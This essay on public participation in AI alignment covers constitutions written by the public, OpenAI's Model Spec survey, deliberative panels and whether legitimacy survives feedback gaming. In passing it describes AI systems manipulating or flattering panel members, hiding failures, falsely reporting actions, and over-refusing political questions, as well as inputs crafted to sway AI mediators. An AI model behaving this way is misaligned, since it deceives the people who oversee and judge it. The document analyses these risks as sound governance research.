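Two AI companies have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had 1,002 Americans help write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and software used the votes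 to identify two groups whose members tended to vote alike.

The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and be left out, even though a majority of each group supported it.

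They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language, and people who used both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

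OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the survey suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest.

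| Trial | Balanced briefing | Discussion | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | Yes | Face to face | Knowledge and changes of opinion |
| Habermas Machine | No | Only through the AI | Approval, agreement, weight given to minorities |
| Collective Constitutional AI | No | None, but people voted on one another's statements | Agreement between groups, the model's bias and abilities |
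| OpenAI's survey | No | None | Agreement with the company's existing rules |

The only trial in the table with both a balanced briefing and face-to-face discussion was not about AI systems. The two trials that shaped a model's rules collected individual opinions, so they provide little evidence on whether deliberation improves feedback. The Habermas Machine comes closest to testing a panel under optimisation pressure, but the researchers optimised its statements for only a few short rounds of discussion, and the people judging the statements could compare them with their own views. A system whose faults are hidden or slow to appear would be a much harder test.

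### Where a panel can be steered

A system doesn't need to fool a panel if the process is already biased. Bias can enter without bad intent, starting with the choice of members. Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because those people had given unusable answers in a pilot. This also excluded some people whom AI may affect even though they know little about it. OpenAI's participants had to read English. In a study of 1,850 Germans described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were less willing to take part in deliberation that an AI facilitated, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Many critics of AI could therefore decline to join an AI-run panel about it.

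Random selection prevents campaigners from packing a panel, but it can miss small groups. If a system seriously harms one person in 500, a random panel of 526 has about a 35% chance of including none of them. If it harms one in 50, the panel will include about ten of them, but when members split into tables of 13, roughly three-quarters of the tables will have nobody who can describe the harm from experience.

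Whoever sets the agenda can decide much of the result. OpenAI acknowledges that the requests it selected shaped the feedback. People who rank four answers can't say that the chatbot shouldn't discuss the subject with children at all, unless one of the answers says so. Huang and colleagues removed suggestions that could not be implemented by training on a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That was sensible for their purpose, but a panel with a wider remit might have wanted to discuss them.

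A briefing about an AI system would depend heavily on its developer, who holds most of the records. Opposing experts can challenge a misleading argument, but they can't object when the developer leaves out a failure they have never heard of.

Facilitators can also influence what a group decides. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people held some discussions with an AI facilitator and some without. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already high. But one version of the facilitator reduced the share given to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and another by 3.8. The facilitators often repeated members' suggestions, which may have given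 unusual ones extra weight.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, so other charities and facilitators might give different results. More important for feedback, people preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed to include everyone, although it didn't make participation more equal. A developer who selected facilitators by participants' ratings would therefore reward the feeling of inclusion. For the same reason, satisfaction surveys are a weak check on steering. In America in One Room, over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence them, which is evidence against obvious pressure but not against subtle influence, which participants might not notice.

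Participants can also steer an AI mediator. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested whether contributions designed to amplify one view or erase another could sway models that write consensus statements. Standard models were widely vulnerable, especially when opinion was closely divided and the contribution read like a reasonable instruction. Combining detection with extra training substantially reduced the problem, though better detectors may encourage subtler attacks.

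### Written principles as a new target

After a panel finishes, someone must turn its statements into a form that training can use. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." In this kind of training, an AI judge picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and the system learns to produce answers the judge would pick.

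The system is then optimising for the judge's reading of the text, which can differ from what the panel meant. Suppose a panel asks for respect for users' decisions, and the judge tends to prefer answers that include the words "it's your choice". Training will teach the system to add those words to every answer, even advice that pressures the user. The panel would object if it saw this, but it no longer meets, so its written constitution acts as a fixed metric, even though thoughtful people wrote it.

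The model trained on the public's constitution may offer a mild example. It refused political questions more often than the other model did, which Huang and colleagues think probably came from principles about impartiality. Refusing is impartial, but some of the people who asked for "balanced" information may have wanted the arguments on both sides, and the researchers didn't ask them. The same model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

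The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. The constitution also had no rule for conflicts between principles, so the panel had no say in many of the difficult cases.

OpenAI's survey shows how the Spec's wording can itself be optimised. In one part of the project, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the Spec and the public, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the AI ranker's choices closer to people's. A change could pass this test because it expressed what people wanted or because it suited the way the ranker interpreted the text. OpenAI warns that the results can depend on which model does the ranking, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

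Developers can also convert judgements into scores without writing general rules. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used a crowd's stated values to write explicit criteria for each request, and found that the resulting scores predicted new people's rankings. Anyone can read the criteria and ask why an answer scored well. Readability is also the main advantage of written principles, because people can find a loophole in a published rule and complain about it, whereas few could find one among a reward model's millions of numbers.

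Trials of deliberation among affected people still need someone to close loopholes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company revises the Spec in response to experience and public feedback. This makes the Spec less rigid, but the company decides which complaints to act on.

### Recall, rejection and their costs

Developers could recall the panel and show it how the trained system behaves. Members who had asked for respect would be well placed to notice if the system merely used respectful phrases. Returning members remember what they meant, but developers have more time to befriend them. Recruiting new members would reduce that risk, but they would need to be briefed from the beginning. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a related trial, not yet run, in which participants could trace how an AI mediator had used their contributions and veto the result.

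A panel could also have the power to reject a system, but this power weakens if developers can keep submitting new versions. Suppose a panel has a 10% chance of approving a harmful version by mistake. If the developers submit ten such versions and the panel's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Limiting the number of submissions would help, as would showing the panel the versions it had already rejected.

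These safeguards take a lot of people's time. America in One Room occupied more than 500 people for a long weekend, yet its small groups had less than ten minutes on average for each of the 47 proposals. If its roughly 40 groups had each examined a different set of 47 chatbot answers, they would have covered about 1,900, a tiny fraction of what a training run produces. Some consultations take far longer. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and the public helped redesign the US system for allocating donated kidneys. Practitioners and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

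AI systems can change much faster than panels can meet. A company that released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, would release about 1,750 between a panel's annual meetings. An AI mediator would shorten the meetings somewhat, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Panels are therefore better suited to setting rules and reviewing samples of behaviour than to approving every update.

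Developers might want to simulate the panel between meetings. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the initial answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In comparisons designed to treat the agents and the people alike, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. Flechtner found that groups of AI agents discussing the subjects of real citizens' assemblies were as courteous and well reasoned in manner as people, but began with only about a third of the diversity of opinion. A system trained to satisfy a simulated panel would therefore face a more agreeable audience than a real panel.

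## Accuracy and legitimacy as separate reasons to consult people

Suppose you invest well, while your friend spends on impulse and likes risky bets. You would manage your friend's money better, but that doesn't entitle you to do it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses this example to separate how well someone decides from whether the decision is theirs to make.

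Most of the evidence on gaming concerns *epistemic accuracy*, or how well feedback tracks the true goal. If accuracy is the only reason to consult people about an AI system, that reason disappears once the system learns to win their approval without serving them. But people may also have a right to a say in decisions that govern them. A decision has *procedural legitimacy* when people have reason to accept it because a fair procedure produced it, whatever the result. American voters rewarded disaster relief and ignored cheaper prevention, yet few people would conclude that they should lose the vote.

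### Consulting people for their judgement

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy on grounds of accuracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a large and varied group can decide better than a few able people, because its members see a problem differently and can combine their views through discussion. Majority voting then cancels some of the remaining errors. The argument is weakest where most members share a blind spot that a system can exploit.

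Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, find gaps in the argument that consulting many people gives more accurate answers, even when nobody games the feedback. If large numbers make a vote reliable, a vote among many experts could be reliable too. The argument also depends on moral questions having correct answers, although uncertainty about this is one of the usual reasons for asking the public. A more modest claim is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Its defenders have to explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests and why flattering chatbots are popular.

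### Consulting people as equals

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) gives a reason to consult people that does not depend on their judging well. People disagree about what is just, and everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. If one group decides for everyone, however wisely, the others cannot see that their interests count equally. Christiano therefore argues that institutions should treat people as equals in a way those people can see for themselves, which he calls *public equality*. His main example is giving everyone an equal say in collective decisions.

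Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers should listen to affected people whether or not this improves the system. In support, they cite studies in which people cared about having a chance to speak, and about whether the people in charge were willing to consider their needs, even when the decision went against them.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) ask which values developers should build into AI when people disagree about values. They reject the answers that a system should simply follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither gives enough guidance when several people have a stake, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They propose using principles produced by a fair process. In *Artificial Intelligence,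 Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) had already argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, rather than true ones.

One possible process is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies to AI. In this thought experiment, people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who could be either a chatbot's user or the sister the user is quarrelling with has little reason to want chatbots that always take the user's side.

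A fair process does not by itself prevent gaming. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to objectives, information, and *principals* (the people on whose behalf a system acts). People could agree on fair objectives and on whose interests count, and still not know that the system was hiding its failures.

On Gabriel and Keeling's account, ratings of single answers have little authority because the people who give them are not choosing principles. Someone who adds a heart to a chatbot's message is not deciding how it should treat everyone else. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Schuster and Kilov go further and argue that RLHF cannot make morally controversial answers politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that RLHF is only a technique for putting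 values into a system, so the public could still decide whose ratings to use and what instructions to give the raters. The companies that trained on hearts and thumbs-up ratings did so without a public mandate of this kind.

### Fair, and better than a coin flip

If a fair procedure were enough, governments could replace elections with coin flips. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, points out that a coin flip costs far less than an election and gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result, because nobody can influence it. Yet nobody would accept it. A defender of public equality could answer that a coin flip ignores everyone's judgement, which is a poor way to respect people as equals. Estlund argues instead that we would reject it because we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

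He also rejects rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that even real expertise does not justify power over people who can reasonably doubt it. In his view, called *epistemic proceduralism*, a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of those that every reasonable point of view could accept.

Estlund's model is the jury trial. A jailer should not free a convict he privately believes is innocent, because trials tend to reach the right verdict through evidence, cross-examination and deliberation. Within limits, a verdict is binding even when it is wrong. If juries convicted people at random, the jailer would have little reason to respect their verdicts.

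On this view, gaming can destroy legitimacy, but only past a threshold. Suppose a citizens' panel decides whether to release AI systems and is right 80% of the time. If the systems learn a persuasive manner that reduces the panel's accuracy to 65%, its decisions can still have authority. At 45%, the panel would do worse than a coin toss and its decisions would lose that authority. Human judgement can fall that low, as it did among some readers in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues.

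Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, judges a procedure by its general tendency to reach good decisions, so one set of misleading questions would not discredit the whole procedure. But training a system to win approval makes misleading questions more common. A procedure's authority also depends on the effort people put in. Estlund accepts that juries would lose the basis of their authority if jurors hardly tried to reach good verdicts, and that a democracy of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would too.

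### Two kinds of critic

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) doubts that AI calls for more public participation. He argues that participation duplicates existing government, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to demand it. He also denies that AI creates a new need for legitimacy. As Wielinga and Buijsman explain, his reason is that AI always works inside an institution that already has the relevant powers. For example, a benefits agency could stop people's payments before it had any software.

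Stone and Mittelstadt reply that automation can create a new relationship of power. When American judges began to use COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who stayed in jail. That influence had previously belonged to the state. Wielinga and Buijsman add that social media networks could not exist in their present form without their algorithms, so no older institution's authority covers them.

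Himmelreich's point about resources is harder to answer. The people most affected by a system often have the least time and money, so those who turn up may not represent them. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, but accept that some people on benefits cannot take part and that officials will have to learn about their needs in other ways. Himmelreich would rather make existing administration more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, concede that democratising AI may have drawbacks but regard eight common arguments against it as misconceptions.

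Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, have nearly the opposite worry, that participation often gives people too little power. They call this "participation-washing". Users who correct a system's mistakes or click on its results are doing unpaid work, often without knowing it. Consultations are usually short, and when a city makes them a condition of planning permission, experts may hold the workshops and ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues recommend that companies ask for users' consent, let them opt out, and pay those who contribute. They also want long-term partnerships with communities, though they doubt companies can easily sustain these partnerships.

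If Sloane and colleagues are right, much feedback has no legitimacy that gaming could destroy. A company that trains on its customers' clicks has used their work, but it cannot claim that they authorised the result.

People also have a stronger claim to a say when they cannot go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant does not coerce a user who can walk to a shop or switch to another assistant, but it would coerce users if everyone had to shop through it. Someone who lives on benefits cannot apply to a rival agency, so they have a stronger claim to a say than someone choosing between chatbots.

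### Whether legitimacy survives gaming

People can believe that a decision is legitimate when it is not. Stone and Mittelstadt note that the public regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Perceived legitimacy is therefore a proxy that developers could game. Wielinga and Buijsman describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people thought an algorithm's way of dividing goods was fairer when they could discuss it and change the result, although 80% of groups changed nothing. They may have been right if the discussion showed them that no other division was better. But a developer who tracked perceived fairness could raise it by adding controls that nobody was likely to use.

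Whether actual legitimacy survives depends on what has gone wrong with the feedback and on where the legitimacy was supposed to come from.

| Problem | Accuracy | Legitimacy from consent | Legitimacy from an equal say | Estlund's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People know too little | Falls | Fails if they cannot tell what they are agreeing to | Survives | Survives while the procedure beats chance |
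| The system misled them | Falls | Fails | Damaged | At risk, because the errors favour the system |
| The system changed what they want | Unclear, because old and new wants conflict | Doubtful unless they agreed to the change | Damaged if the influence was hidden | Unclear without an agreed right answer |

Stone and Mittelstadt explain that consent has to be informed and voluntary. In Estlund's example, someone agrees to hand over a car under threat of death, and the agreement has no moral effect. Deception also undermines consent, because people have not agreed to what they actually get. If an assistant falsely tells a traveller that it has booked a flight, and the traveller praises it, the traveller has not consented to being lied to. This is true even if the developers did not intend the lie, because the traveller is just as uninformed. The developers' intentions do matter for blame,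 and they have less excuse if they discover the problem and carry on training.

Manipulation also undermines an equal say by giving extra influence to whoever benefits from it. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to keep a system, and the system can reliably manipulate 20 of them into voting to keep it. Its opponents then need 51 of the other 80 votes, or about 64%, so the company behind the system in effect has 20 votes. Ordinary persuasion wins votes too, but opponents can hear a public argument and answer it, which they can't do when the system flatters 20 people in private conversations.

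Ignorance does less damage to legitimacy than to accuracy. A citizen who has never heard of a reward model has as much right to vote on AI policy as an engineer, just as people who cannot explain inflation may vote on economic policy. But ignorance is a serious problem if legitimacy rests on consent. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that everyone could ever understand automated decisions well enough to give meaningful consent, and think consent can legitimise only low-stakes systems. Ignorance is also hard to distinguish from deception when a developer knows about a fault and doesn't disclose it.

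### People who knowingly prefer flattery

Suppose someone says of a chatbot, "I know it flatters me, and I like it." Some of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o may have felt this way. Nobody has deceived such a person about the chatbot's manner, so their choice is hard to dismiss as invalid. Stone and Mittelstadt remark that a girl can choose her birthday dinner whatever her brother would prefer. She does not have to be a good judge of nutrition, because the choice is hers.

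But someone who agrees to compliments may not realise that flattery can make them more self-centred, and so may not have agreed to that effect. The choice also affects other people. If a flattering chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, she is harmed too, and she had no say in his choice of chatbot. If months of flattery created the person's preference, it would be worth asking them again after a few weeks without it.

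If people understand the effects of what they prefer, and those effects fall mainly on themselves, their right to choose is a good reason to respect the preference. A developer could do so without training a model on it, for example by offering a flattering manner as a setting that users switch on and off. If the developer rewarded flattery in training, the model might flatter people who never asked for it, and flatter those who did more than they had agreed to. A right to choose between products also does not oblige a company to make any particular one.

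### Dividing the questions in a benefits system

Wielinga and Buijsman give the example of automated systems that Dutch authorities used to detect fraud. Civil servants in municipalities often developed such systems on their own authority, so the citizens affected had no say in the decision, even through their elected representatives.

Imagine an agency that uses a model to suspend benefit claims it suspects are false. Training this model on anyone's approval would be a mistake. Training on claimants' satisfaction would reward it for paying everybody, and training on the general public's might reward it for suspending claims from unpopular groups. But the agency still has to choose how strict the model should be. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 claims are false.

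| Setting | False claims stopped | Honest claims suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 100 |
| Strict | 160 | 540 |

If each false claim costs $2,000, the strict setting saves an extra $120,000 and suspends 440 more honest people, a saving of about $273 for each of them. Measurement cannot settle whether saving $273 is worth making an honest person wait three weeks for the rent money. Stone and Mittelstadt expect reasonable people to disagree about a similar trade-off in predicting which offenders will reoffend.

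Claimants know best what a suspension is like, from borrowing money and arguing with the landlord to dreading the next official letter. Other citizens pay for false claims, so they should also have a say in the trade-off between the harm of suspensions and the cost of false claims. A panel briefed on the error rates could consider this trade-off.

Neither group can supply the error rates. A woman whose payments stop by mistake knows about her own case, but not whether it is one of ten or one of 500, and people with false claims will not report that the model missed them. If investigators check only the 700 claims that the strict setting suspends, they will miss the 40 false claims it lets through, so they need a random sample that includes approved claims. To find out whether suspensions leave people poorer or sicker five years later, researchers need long-term records and a similar group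 of people for comparison.

| Question | Best source of an answer |
|---|---|
| What does a suspension do to someone's life? | Claimants and their families |
| How many honest people may the agency suspend to stop one false claim? | Claimants and other citizens who have seen the error rates |
| How often is the model wrong, and about whom? | Independent checks of random samples |
| What has happened to suspended people five years later? | Long-term records and a comparison group |
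| Was this particular suspension a mistake? | An appeal |

People's answers can improve the measurements. If claimants say that fear of suspension stops people from applying, researchers can start counting abandoned applications. Steingrüber and Baum describe mixed arrangements of this kind, in which the public identifies the considerations that matter and experts add any the public missed.

Somebody also has to decide how to combine the public's answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that adding up people's views only moves the moral judgement elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. For instance, if every citizen's view on strictness counts equally, people who live on benefits will be heavily outnumbered, but giving claimants more weight has to be justified.

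### Vetoes and appeals

A policy that everyone helped to choose can still go wrong in a particular case. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes how a government decides on a welfare policy from how an automated procedure applies it to individuals. A vote on the policy does little to help someone whose payment has stopped by mistake. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that such a person must be able to learn the reason, complain, have the error corrected and, if necessary, receive compensation.

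In an appeal, a claimant supplies facts about her case, such as a payslip that the agency overlooked, and an official with the power to restore her payments checks them. She can win even if everyone else is happy with the system, and the result doesn't depend on her general judgement.

Appeals and vetoes give people power without making their approval a training target. If a panel that included claimants could block the strict setting, its decision would bind the agency, but the model would have no approval score to raise. This protection ends if the agency trains the model to get past the panel or keeps resubmitting it for approval.

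Appeals are especially easy to turn into a bad target. If 10% of the 540 honest people appeal, the agency receives 54 appeals. An agency that trained its model to reduce this number could start suspending people who seldom appeal, perhaps because they are ill or cannot read the letters. If it wrongly suspended 540 of those people and only 2% appealed, it would receive about 11 appeals for the same number of mistakes. It would be safer to use successful appeals to find out what the model gets wrong and random checks to count its errors.

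Vetoes have a different weakness, as they favour whatever is already in place. If overworked staff wrongly suspended 800 honest people a year under the old system, and the strict model would suspend 540, blocking it would leave 260 more people a year without their money. A panel's veto could instead send the proposal back to the legislature with reasons, which would suit Himmelreich's preference for improving existing democratic institutions.

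No legislature authorises a company's chatbot. Its users can leave for a competitor, but someone harmed by the advice it gives to other people doesn't have that option. That person's only way to have a say may be to complain to a regulator or a court.
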